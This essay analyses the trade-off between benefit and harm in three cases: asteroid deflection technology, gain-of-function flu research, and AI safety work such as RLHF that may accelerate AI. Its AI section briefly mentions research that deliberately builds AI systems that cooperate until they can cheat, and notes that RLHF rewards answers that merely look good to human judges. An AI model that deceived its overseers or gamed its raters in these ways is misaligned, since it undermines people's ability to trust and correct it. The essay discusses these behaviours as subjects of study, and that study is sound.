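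Deflecting an asteroid into the Earth is harder than deflecting it away. A defender can push an asteroid in almost any direction, but an attacker needs accurate tracking and repeated corrections to hit a small target. This matters most to an attacker who wants to destroy a particular city or country. An asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe would do so wherever it landed, so the extra difficulty is smaller for existential risk. Founders Pledge doesn't estimate how much harder targeting is, and Sagan and Ostro had already allowed for some extra difficulty.

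An asteroid would also be a slow weapon. Founders Pledge cites a study by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that at best months would pass between an attacker deciding to use an asteroid and hitting anything. Other countries might notice and deflect it. Sagan and Ostro also expected many countries to watch an object like 1991 OA closely as it approached, but they doubted that everyone would share the data, or that anyone would pay to monitor nuclear explosions 300 million kilometres away.

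A country can deflect an asteroid aimed at it only if it has deflection technology of its own. If other countries are going to develop the technology anyway, having it also protects against their misuse, which raises b. If they aren't, the first country to build it creates the danger it would then need to defend against. Sagan and Ostro thought it wildly unrealistic to spread the technology among many countries so that each could check the others.

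Founders Pledge also points out that anyone able to steer a large asteroid could make other weapons of mass destruction more cheaply. Nuclear states already have missiles, and a group that wanted to kill everyone could more easily obtain a contagious biological weapon. This is probably the best reason to expect a low h. If a group would otherwise have released a pathogen with the same chance of success, giving it the means to use an asteroid doesn't increase the total risk.

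The argument that attackers have cheaper weapons applies less well to someone who takes over a system that others have paid for. Founders Pledge considers the possibility that a terrorist group or rogue state could hack into a deflection mission. They could do this only during a real emergency or a test on a large asteroid, and a system designed to push an asteroid away might not be precise enough to steer one into the Earth. Avoiding large-scale tests would therefore lower h, as would a rule that only international groups may carry out deflections.

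(Founders Pledge also reproduces some figures that make small asteroids look far more dangerous than they are. Its table gives the energy of an asteroid 100 to 300 metres across as four million megatons. Energy grows with volume, so if 1.5 kilometres corresponds to 100,000 megatons, an asteroid 300 metres across and moving at the same speed releases about 800. Small asteroids are plentiful, but they are not extinction weapons.)

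The danger could grow if people settle other planets. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whom Founders Pledge discusses, thinks a war fought with asteroids is more plausible between planets than between countries on Earth. Asteroid mining would also give more people the means to move large objects. Founders Pledge replies that attackers in such a future would have faster and more precise weapons, such as powerful energy beams.

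Ord thinks it extremely unlikely that people will cause an asteroid impact themselves, but says that this may still be a bigger risk than a natural impact. When the natural risk is one in a million, "extremely unlikely" isn't enough to show that deflection technology adds less risk than it removes.

### Searching first and building later

Sagan and Ostro supported searching for asteroids and thought Spaceguard, a proposed survey with six telescopes, was a sensible precaution. It would find more than 95% of the asteroids over a kilometre across within 30 years, for $300 million. But they opposed building a deflection system before the search had found anything to deflect. Astronomers would probably find dangerous asteroids decades or centuries before impact, so Sagan and Ostro expected that waiting would barely reduce safety and that later technology would be cheaper and safer.

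Searching for asteroids does not change their orbits, so if every known asteroid turns out to miss, our estimate of the risk falls but the Earth is no safer than before. A search makes people safer only if it finds an asteroid on a collision course and they can then deflect it or prepare for the impact. Searching first and deflecting only when needed keeps most of b. It also keeps h low, because the chance of finding an asteroid over a kilometre across that will hit the Earth this century is only about 1 in 120,000.

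The benefit of building a system now is therefore only what it adds to searching and waiting. Suppose 80% of dangerous asteroids would be found early enough to build a system from scratch. Waiting then keeps 80% of the 9 × 10⁻⁷ benefit, and building now adds the other 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. Assuming waiting carries almost no misuse risk, building now is better only if misuse of the system would add less than 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ to the chance of catastrophe. This limit is one-fifth of the limit found by comparing deflection with no protection at all.

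Searching for asteroids also has side effects. A fuller catalogue gives anyone who can already move an asteroid more asteroids to choose from. Sagan and Ostro also worried that the public would see maps crowded with the orbits of 30,000 objects, hear of thousands of near misses, and demand protection against threats that didn't exist. They recommended determining orbits accurately and educating the public, which would lower h by reducing the pressure to build a deflection system too early.

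Surveys have since strengthened the case for waiting. When Sagan and Ostro wrote, astronomers knew of about 200 asteroids whose orbits cross the Earth's. By January 2025, according to Nugent and colleagues, they had found 11,186 near-Earth objects thought to be at least 140 metres across, and none of these had a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth. As of April 2026, no known asteroid had a rating above zero on the Palermo scale, which compares an object's danger with the average background danger from objects at least as large. But the search is still far behind schedule. The United States Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects over 140 metres by 2020, and surveys have found only about half.

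### The DART test

The case for waiting assumes that engineers could build a system that works the first time. NASA tested one method in 2022, when its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a moon about 150 metres across that orbits a larger asteroid. The impact changed the moon's speed by 2.6 millimetres a second and its orbital period by 33 minutes. The European Space Agency's Hera mission is due to examine the results up close in 2026, the science magazine Nautilus reports.

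Changing the velocity of an asteroid of the same size by 2.6 millimetres a second would shift it by one Earth radius, about 6,400 kilometres, in 78 years if the distance built up at that speed. A push along the asteroid's path also changes the length of its orbit, which roughly triples the shift, so about 26 years would be enough. This is why Nugent and colleagues write that years to decades of warning are needed.

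DART makes much less difference to existential risk. An asteroid a kilometre across has about 300 times the mass of one 150 metres across, so a similar spacecraft would change its speed by only about a three-hundredth as much, and moving it by one Earth radius would take more than 7,000 years. DART shows that people may be able to prevent a regional disaster, which is a good reason to have tested it, but it adds little to b for the impacts that could end civilisation. For the same reason, an attacker with a copy of DART could not steer a large asteroid into the Earth within any useful time, so DART also adds little to h.

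Moving a large asteroid with less than a few centuries' warning would probably take nuclear explosives. Ord suggests they might be among the safer methods, because they are powerful enough to knock an asteroid off course but too crude to aim it at a particular country. But Sagan and Ostro describe a series of small explosions, with careful tracking of the asteroid after each one, which is the kind of control an attacker would need. A single large explosion would be cruder but might break the asteroid apart. The features that make nuclear deflection more reliable therefore raise both b and h.

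A gravity tractor, a spacecraft that hovers beside an asteroid and slowly pulls it with its gravity, would be harder to use in secret because it has to pull for so long. This lowers h, but it may also lower b, because the method could be too slow for a large asteroid. *Threat Mitigation*, a 2006 paper on the idea, warns that a slow deflection that fails partway could endanger people who were safe before. An asteroid that was going to hit one country might hit another instead. This risk matters only for asteroids that would cause regional damage, since larger ones could threaten everyone wherever they hit.

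### Little room for side effects

The natural risk from asteroids is so small that even a slight increase in a larger danger could outweigh everything deflection achieves. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. If a programme of nuclear deflection raised that chance by 9 × 10⁻⁷, which is less than a tenth of one per cent of its current level, the increase would cancel the intended effect even if nobody ever misused an asteroid.

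Treaties of 1963 and 1967 forbid nuclear weapons in space, and a standing exception for asteroid defence could weaken them. It could also give governments a reason to keep large warheads they would otherwise dismantle. Scientific American's *NASA's Flimsy Argument for Nuclear Weapons* argues that nuclear deflection becomes less likely to be needed as asteroid surveys near completion, so the benefit that could justify such an exception is shrinking.

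An effect of this size could just as easily be favourable. Sagan and Ostro hoped that the shared threat of asteroids might improve international relations. If working together on asteroid defence lowered the risk from nuclear war by a tenth of one per cent, that would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 10⁻⁶, slightly more than deflecting the asteroids would.

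## Case: laboratory work that makes viruses more transmissible

In the early 2000s a bird flu virus, H5N1, killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it seldom spread between people. Researchers feared it would evolve to spread easily while staying as deadly. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* recounts how two laboratories independently looked for genetic markers of spread between mammals, which health agencies could watch for in wild strains. In the process they created strains that spread between mammals more easily than the natural virus. Supporters also hoped to use the markers to identify, before a pandemic began, which wild strains needed a vaccine.

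Most people call this gain-of-function research, though the term also covers plenty of harmless work. The research is intended to prevent pandemics or make them milder. Its main side effect is the chance that a laboratory worker catches an altered virus and starts a pandemic. Flu researchers voluntarily paused the work in early 2012, planning to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted more than eight months. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for such work on influenza and on the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS, according to the minutes of its biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB (2016).

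### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

We have no past cases from which to estimate how often a ruler would aim an asteroid at the Earth, but we do have records of laboratory accidents. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) used such records in a four-step calculation they call illustrative.

1. **Infection.** American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, reported four infections among staff in 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% per laboratory-year.
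2. **Spread.** A simulation put the chance that one infected worker starts an uncontrolled outbreak of transmissible flu at 10% to 20%. Simpler models give anything from 5% to 60%. Multiplying by 0.2% gives a chance of a pandemic between 0.01% and 0.12% per laboratory-year.
3. **Deaths.** Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was then about seven billion. If between 1% and 60% of those infected die, the pandemic kills between 17 million and 1.6 billion people.
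4. **Expected deaths.** The low figures multiply to 0.01% × 17 million, or about 1,700 deaths per laboratory-year. The high ones multiply to 0.12% × 1.6 billion, or about 1.9 million.

(Lipsitch and Inglesby print the death toll as 2 million to 1.4 billion and the expected deaths as 2,000 to 1.4 million. Their 2,000 fits a toll of about 20 million, so the "2 million" is probably a slip.)

They repeat the calculation with records from the laboratories of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), where staff had three infections in 634,500 hours, or about one for every hundred full-time worker-years. This gives a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of a pandemic per *worker*-year, and an expected toll of 10,000 to more than 10 million deaths.

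The top of the first range is about 1,100 times the bottom, mostly because the share of infected people who die varies by a factor of 60. The chance of spread varies by a factor of 12. Lipsitch and Inglesby also say the whole range might be too high, because laboratories that do this work often take extra precautions and a strain that spreads between animals may not spread between people. It might also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, so the true infection rate at level 3 is higher than 0.2%.

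### Fouchier's reply

Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, led one of the two bird flu projects. His reply, *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), starts from the same American record and adjusts it for the precautions in his own laboratory, which ten people can enter. He concluded that an infection there would spread beyond the first worker far less often than once in 33 billion years (a probability below 3 × 10⁻¹¹ a year). That is 40 million times lower than the 0.12% at the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range.

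The table breaks the 40 million into its factors. The answers come from Lipsitch and Inglesby's (2015) *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*.

| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Divides the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus, and his laboratory has 10 workers, not the average 34 | 14 | A record with no cases is compatible with a rate of up to 0.15% per laboratory-year, and other countries have had viral infections |
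| Sealed cabinets, trained staff, working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 2.9 | Many workers in the accident records already had vaccines, so this counts them twice |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The same double counting, and the drugs may not work on an altered strain |
| Vaccinated and treated staff shed less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 at best |
| Quarantine | 100 | No data support the number, and quarantine requires somebody to notice the infection |
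| The strains are adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Unproven, and at odds with the original reason for the work |

The two largest reductions, a factor of 100 each for shedding and quarantine, depend mostly on somebody noticing the infection in time. Fouchier argues that alarms and inspections make an unnoticed exposure unlikely, but he gives no probability. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite a simulation in which detection failed around 5% to 15% of the time.

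Suppose one infection in ten goes unnoticed, so that nobody quarantines or treats the worker, and that vaccination alone does little to reduce shedding. On Fouchier's highest figure for spread, halved to allow for the virus's adaptation to ferrets, an unnoticed infection has a 30% chance of spreading. The overall chance that an infection spreads is then about 3%, a thousand times his figure of 0.003%. The 33 billion years become 33 million, and better quarantine can't lengthen them because nobody knows to quarantine these workers.

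Only the starting infection rate changes the result nearly as much. Fouchier uses less than one infection per 70,000 person-years, counting everybody with permission to enter a laboratory, however rarely they go in. Lipsitch and Inglesby prefer the NIAID rate of one per hundred years of full-time work, which is 700 times higher. If we change these two inputs and keep Fouchier's other factors, ten full-time workers would cause a pandemic about once in 47,000 years, a 0.002% chance each year. The gap between his estimate and the 0.12% shrinks from a factor of 40 million to a factor of about 60.

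Some accidents also happen outside the high-containment laboratory. In the three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that had recently made the news, staff moved dangerous material out of high containment because they believed it was harmless or uncontaminated. Even the best safety cabinets in the original building don't protect people in the building that receives the material. Fouchier's calculation omits this route, and when an estimate is as low as 3 × 10⁻¹¹, the failures it omits matter more than the ones it includes.

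The evidence doesn't support the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range either, since reaching it requires the worst values for both spread and deaths. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that none of the 11 infections reported by American laboratories of all safety levels from 2004 to 2010 spread to anyone else. This is mildly reassuring, though 11 is a small number and none of the infections involved a transmissible flu.

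### What the government's study could measure

During the funding pause, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits independently. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, its principal investigator, Casagrande (2016), describes an eight-month study in three parts: a quantitative assessment of accidents, a "semi-quantitative" assessment of deliberate misuse, and an assessment of benefits, which he doesn't describe as quantitative.

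Even the part on accidents estimated only how much the risk changes when a laboratory works with an altered strain instead of a natural one. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explain that too much basic data was missing to estimate the absolute risk, although researchers could collect it. A relative figure can help a laboratory choose between two strains. But if an altered strain triples the risk, we can't compare that increase with a benefit unless we know how large the risk was with the natural strain.

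*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* nevertheless takes absolute numbers from Gryphon's report. It puts the chance that this research causes an accidental pandemic in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. It doubles that range to allow for misuse, which Gryphon judged about as serious as accidents, and multiplies by four, assuming that three-quarters of the work happens elsewhere. The result is a worldwide risk of 0.016% to 0.8% a year. These numbers are rough at best, given what Gryphon's staff say about the missing data.

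### How much the research would have to prevent

Fouchier points out that natural flu pandemics have come about once every 30 years, so the next pandemic is far more likely to start in nature than in a laboratory. That is probably true, but b is only the part of the natural risk that the research removes. If natural pandemics have a 3.3% chance of starting each year, and caused and prevented pandemics are equally bad, the research breaks even when it prevents these shares of them:

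| Estimate | Chance of causing a pandemic, per year | Share of natural pandemics to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Fouchier, his laboratory | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | About 1 in a billion |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, one laboratory, low | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, one laboratory, high | 0.12% | 3.6% |
| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, all laboratories, low | 0.016% | 0.5% |
| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, all laboratories, high | 0.8% | 24% |

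If Fouchier is right about the risk, almost any benefit justifies the work. Under the other estimates, the work is justified only if it noticeably reduces how often pandemics happen. The table compares one year's risk with one year's benefit, but a discovery may stay useful for longer. If a year's work stays useful for thirty years, it needs to prevent only a thirtieth as much each year. However, published results also stay available to anyone who wants to misuse them.

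Supporters can point out that the CDC has sent teams to Cambodia because bird flu there carried markers identified in the ferret work, and that it relied on such markers to judge the threat from another strain, H7N9. Lipsitch and Inglesby answer that nobody knows whether those strains were more dangerous than average. Nobody has ever identified a pandemic flu strain in advance, and the strain that caused the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the markers experts had treated as a warning sign.

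Lipsitch and Inglesby also object to comparing the research with doing nothing, because the money and staff could go to other work on flu, most of which carries little or no pandemic risk. They count only the benefits this research achieves beyond the best alternative. Unexpected discoveries add little to the case for it, because other flu research may produce them too. This comparison seems right for a funder with a fixed budget, and it makes the shares in the table harder to reach.

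Fouchier's doubts about ferrets apply to both the risks and the benefits of the work. If strains adapted to ferrets spread poorly in people, an accident is less dangerous, but the markers are also a worse guide to which wild strains threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby illustrate this with a hypothetical case in which a quarter of the altered strains would be highly dangerous to people and the rest would be weak. The accident risk falls to a quarter, but at least three out of four warnings based on the markers are false alarms. Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans*, compared 240 estimates and found that spread between ferrets explains 66% of the variation between flu subtypes in how readily they spread between people. So ferrets are a fairly good guide, which raises both b and h.

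### Adding the risk of extinction

So far the comparison has counted pandemics. A longtermist would add that a pandemic might end civilisation, and that this small chance matters more than all the other deaths. Call the expected number of natural pandemics that a year's work prevents N, and the expected number it causes A. Let x be the chance that a prevented pandemic would have been an existential catastrophe, and y the same chance for a caused one. (This counts each catastrophe as a loss of all of V, though one with survivors might destroy only part of it.) Then:

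b = N × x and h = A × y

If x and y are equal, b exceeds h exactly when N exceeds A, so the threat of extinction doesn't affect which is larger. For example, suppose one in 10,000 pandemics of either kind is an existential catastrophe. A laboratory at the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range has a 10⁻⁴ chance a year of causing a pandemic, so it adds 10⁻⁸ to the annual risk of existential catastrophe. With V at 10¹⁶, that is an expected loss of a hundred million lives, compared with about 1,700 from the direct deaths. But if the same laboratory prevents 0.3% of natural pandemics, it also reduces the risk by 10⁻⁸ and saves an expected hundred million lives. An advocate and a critic can therefore both cite the hundred million, but the figure doesn't help either of them judge whether the laboratory should do the work.

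The research does more good than harm if N/A is greater than y/x. So the two sides need to ask whether the pandemics the research causes are more likely to be extreme than the ones it prevents.

### Whether caused pandemics are likelier to be extreme

Ord puts the existential risk from natural pandemics at 0.01% over the next century and from engineered ones at 3%, which is 300 times higher. These figures combine how often each kind happens with how bad it would be, so they don't give y/x. A survey of participants at a conference in Oxford in 2008, which *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports, asked about the two separately:

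| Before 2100 | Kills more than a billion people | Causes human extinction | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% | 1 in 100 |
| Engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% | 1 in 5 |

Dividing one survey answer by another is crude, but it suggests that the participants thought an engineered pandemic of this size was about 20 times more likely to kill everyone than a natural one. If y/x were 20, every share in the break-even table would be 20 times higher. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, one laboratory would have to prevent between 6% and 72% of natural pandemics to break even. On the high worldwide estimate, even preventing all of them would not be enough.

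A ratio of 20 is probably too high for accidents, because "engineered" includes viruses designed and released to kill. An accident in a flu laboratory involves a modified natural virus that nobody wants to spread. Still, there are reasons to think y is above average. Researchers chose H5N1 because it kills a large share of known patients, whereas the 2009 flu spread around the world and killed perhaps 100,000 to 200,000 people through respiratory illness. Humanity has also survived every natural pandemic so far, which limits how large x can plausibly be for natural pandemics in general, but there is no such record for altered strains.

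Fouchier expects the opposite. Viruses that researchers adapt to one species often become weaker in others, and the 60% death rate for H5N1 may be a large overestimate because people with mild cases never see a doctor. He adds that no ferret died after catching the virus through the air. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that only six ferrets caught it that way, so the true death rate in ferrets could be as high as 46%. They accept that doctors may have missed some mild human cases but see little evidence that doctors missed many.

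An average natural pandemic is also the wrong comparison. This research is supposed to prevent pandemics of dangerous bird flu, and if it works, it will mostly prevent ones that resemble the laboratory strains. In that case x is higher than it is for natural pandemics in general, and y/x may be close to 1. If an escaped strain would be exceptionally deadly because H5N1 is exceptionally deadly, the same is true of the natural H5N1 pandemic that the research might avert.

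This reply doesn't cover deliberate misuse. Lipsitch and Inglesby mention two routes to it, theft from a laboratory and re-creation from published results. A person who took either would be trying to do as much harm as possible. Extinction risk may therefore leave the comparison roughly unchanged for accidents, but it probably counts against the research when misuse is considered. Gryphon could only partly quantify the risk of misuse, and *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, notes that it may be impossible to estimate with confidence.

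### Policy in 2025 and 2026

American policy has moved against the research. In May 2025 Executive Order 14292 suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order also required the White House science office to plan oversight of work that the government doesn't fund, which earlier policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

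On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced its 2024 oversight policy with a ban on federal funding. It covers research that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026), a critic of this kind of work, reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's.

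A second category, *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research, can still receive funding if an independent body finds that it doesn't meet the definition of the banned kind. Applicants must submit a full risk-benefit assessment. Under the policy, an experiment has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome only if experts would expect that outcome with more than a trivial likelihood, which excludes outcomes that are possible but very unlikely. This is a practical way to limit paperwork, but it has the same weakness as the rules for ignoring small probabilities, since many experiments that each fall below the threshold could together add a good deal to h.

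The ban rests on a judgment about b and h. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), an official summary, says the policy stops work with the highest risks to society "without commensurate benefits". The policy itself includes no estimate of b or h. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that infectious disease experts fear the ban will weaken preparation for future outbreaks.

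Much of the policy has yet to take effect. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps suspended projects on hold until agencies publish their guidance and set up the review body. The guidance is due by 17 November 2026, 120 days after the policy's date, and the review body by 18 October, 90 days after it.

A separate proposal could supply some of the data that Gryphon lacked. Current NIH rules require reports of accidents with genetically altered material. In August, NIH (2026) published a draft that would extend these rules to natural pathogens and require a report of every incident at the two highest containment levels. The draft, open for comment until 19 October, would apply only to institutions with NIH support. To calculate an accident rate from the reports, somebody would also have to record the hours people work in those laboratories, as NIAID did.

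The funding ban can have side effects of its own. Its drafters acknowledge that stopping the work would require new legislation, and they can only encourage institutions without federal money to adopt similar oversight. Some of the research may therefore move to private laboratories or to other countries, where safety standards might be lower, as Lipsitch and Inglesby warned. If the accident rate there were three times as high, the ban would reduce the risk of an accidental pandemic only if more than two-thirds of the work stopped instead of moving.

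## Case: AI safety work that speeds up AI development

The danger in AI safety work is less obvious than in making a flu strain more transmissible, because the harm can come from safety work that succeeds. A method that makes an AI system behave better often makes it more useful as well, and a useful product attracts customers, investors and competitors. If powerful AI then arrives sooner, people have less time to learn how to control it. Here b is the fall in risk from the better methods, and h is the rise in risk from the lost time.

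### Training models on people's judgments

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model learns to continue text by processing enormous amounts of it, which makes its output plausible but not necessarily true or helpful. In RLHF, developers show people several of the model's answers to the same question and ask which is best. They use these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Then they repeatedly adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

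Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI system, meaning to get it to do what people want, is to have people rate what it does and train it to do more of what they rate highly. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought this was impractical. He wanted to show that it worked and then move on to supervising systems whose work people can't easily judge. One planned method was debate, in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge.

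Christiano accepts that RLHF rewards answers that look good to the people judging them, including some bad ones. But he argues that researchers can learn more about such failures by building and studying the simple version than by trying to predict them, and that they need working basic methods before they can make progress on harder ones.

The same training made language models easier to sell. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. A commenter on Christiano's post cites an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months later, the fastest growth of any consumer app in history.

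### How much RLHF sped up AI

Christiano concludes that early RLHF work had significant value for safety. But he also makes what he calls a wild guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent during those years, and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

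He expects safety research to contribute little to overall AI progress, because safety researchers are a small part of the field, aren't trying to speed it up, and work in an area where each extra person adds less than the last. He also thought RLHF wasn't yet very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He thinks it's unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want, and compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and unpopular.

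One commenter, Oliver Habryka, strongly disagreed. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020. ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and Habryka put its effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and that ChatGPT gave them one in a form they could use. He expected that a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

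They had two pieces of evidence, both inconclusive. The first was a pair of OpenAI models, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF. Christiano saw real but modest differences between them, though OpenAI may also have changed other things. The second was Microsoft's chatbot for its search engine Bing, nicknamed Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and he took its behaviour as a sign that companies couldn't sell a chatbot without the method. But this was a guess about its training, and another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained Sydney badly, because earlier models without RLHF didn't share all its faults.

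Habryka's and Christiano's estimates were closer once they converted the effect into time. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he put the effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. Habryka gave the new money three to five times as much weight as other AI investment, because he expected more of it to go directly into building general-purpose AI. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse, and arrived at 8 to 16 weeks. His range is four to eight times Christiano's, a much smaller gap than the factor of 40 million between Fouchier and his critics.

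Some of the safety research that Christiano recommends is more like the virus work. He favours deliberately building small examples of dangerous behaviour, such as a system that cooperates until it has a chance to cheat, so that researchers can study them. A commenter objects that the most realistic examples would need many of the abilities of future dangerous systems, so building them also makes AI more capable.

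### From lost time to added risk

To compare the acceleration with the benefit, we have to convert it into a probability of catastrophe. Let m be the number of months by which a piece of work brings powerful AI forward, and r the added risk for each month of preparation lost. Then:

h = m × r

The work breaks even when m × r equals b, or in other words when m = b/r.

Suppose that each month of preparation lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, so that two years would lower it by nearly five, and that RLHF's safety benefits lower it by 0.1 percentage points. Nobody has measured either number. The break-even point is then 0.1/0.2, or half a month. The table applies these values to the estimates above.

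| Estimate | Acceleration | h, in percentage points | Net shift if b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, his own work from 2017 to 2020 | About 4 days | 0.03 | +0.07 |
| Christiano, ChatGPT's release, low | 1 week | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Christiano, ChatGPT's release, high | 4 weeks | 0.18 | −0.08 |
| Habryka, ChatGPT's release, low | 8 weeks | 0.37 | −0.27 |
| Habryka, ChatGPT's release, high | 16 weeks | 0.74 | −0.64 |

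The last four rows count all of ChatGPT's impact as an effect of RLHF. Habryka attributes at least half of that impact to RLHF. If we attribute exactly half, Christiano's estimate falls from four weeks to two, almost exactly the break-even point, and Habryka's estimates still show a net harm.

With V at 10¹⁶, each week of acceleration loses nearly five trillion lives in expectation, and the assumed benefit saves ten trillion. The break-even point is half a month whatever V is, but it does depend on r. If r were 0.02 percentage points per month instead of 0.2, the break-even point would be five months and every row would show a net benefit.

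### Which months are lost

The risk per lost month, r, probably changes as AI improves. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pausing AI development in 2023 would have made little sense. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or do much to deceive people, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks current models are well worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, r was low in 2023 and is high now.

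Suppose ChatGPT had come out a month later and every later advance had also come a month later. Researchers would have had an extra month with the weak models of 2022 and exactly as long as before with each stronger one, including those of 2026. In that case, the month they lost because ChatGPT came out when it did was one of the less valuable ones. Christiano similarly argues that a week lost to his own early work mattered little, because few people in 2018 were doing anything to reduce the risk from AI.

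But ChatGPT may also have made later progress faster by attracting money and rivals that stayed in the field. If the last stage before dangerous AI takes eleven months instead of twelve, the lost month is one of the most valuable. If r is 0.02 for early months and 0.2 for late ones, losing a month from the last stage adds ten times as much risk as losing an early month. Habryka worried a lot about the number of companies entering the field, and Christiano suggested that this probably mattered more than the date.

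Some preparation also depends more on how much time passes than on how good the models are. The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that Amodei himself writes that passing laws can take time. If AI arrives a month early, legislators lose a month of preparation, even if researchers lose nothing useful.

### Avoiding a later jump

Christiano thinks speeding up AI a little can also lower the risk. If safety researchers had held RLHF back, people would have gone on underestimating what language models could do. Progress would have been slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt when somebody noticed. AI researchers call this build-up of unused potential an overhang. Christiano would likewise much rather the first systems able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because slowing the growth of spending now leaves more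 room for it to grow quickly later.

Let j be the reduction in risk from avoiding the jump. The formula becomes:

h = m × r − j

Christiano expects that effects like these would cancel most of the benefit of slowing down by avoiding RLHF. If "most" means 80%, h falls to a fifth of its previous size, and the break-even point moves from half a month to two and a half months. An acceleration of eight weeks, Habryka's lower estimate, would then do more good than harm, but 16 weeks, his higher estimate, still would not. If j is larger than m × r, h is negative and the acceleration is a second benefit.

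Commenters raised two objections. The first is that people could respond to an overhang by agreeing not to rush, so the jump would never come and the time gained would be pure benefit. The second concerns Christiano's belief that most useful safety work will happen once researchers have systems close to the dangerous ones. Better AI may help safety researchers generate and check ideas, but it helps reckless developers in the same way.

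The first objection seems weak for a method as easy to copy as RLHF, since a single company could break the agreement. It is stronger for progress that depends on large chip purchases, which governments can see and restrict. j is a guess, based on little evidence, about how developers would have behaved if nobody had worked on RLHF early.

### If somebody else would have done it

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that doing something *sooner* matters, and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. On the possible harm, he said that a negative effect "must be quantitatively compared against positive effects", which is the comparison between b and h.

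A project's benefit and harm both depend on what others would have done without it. Let q be the share of the project's effects that would not have happened otherwise. The project's net shift is then q(b − h), and q cancels from the ratio b/h just as V does. A researcher who discounts the harm because somebody else would have done the work must therefore discount the benefit by the same proportion. Habryka complains that people who worked on RLHF didn't do this, and told him both that others would have done the work anyway and that it was valuable because others probably wouldn't have.

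The share can legitimately differ between the two effects. Christiano says his team developed RLHF before it mattered commercially, and that companies would have developed it once it did. Suppose his team developed it three years earlier than companies would have, and it became profitable only near the end of those three years. Safety researchers would have gained three years of use, while companies might have gained a few weeks.

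This defence is weakest on what researchers could do with the three years. Christiano concedes that most of the follow-up work to RLHF didn't go well with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only later. Debate and related methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected to give interesting results. He finds this the most compelling argument against the value of his work, because safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that suited small models.

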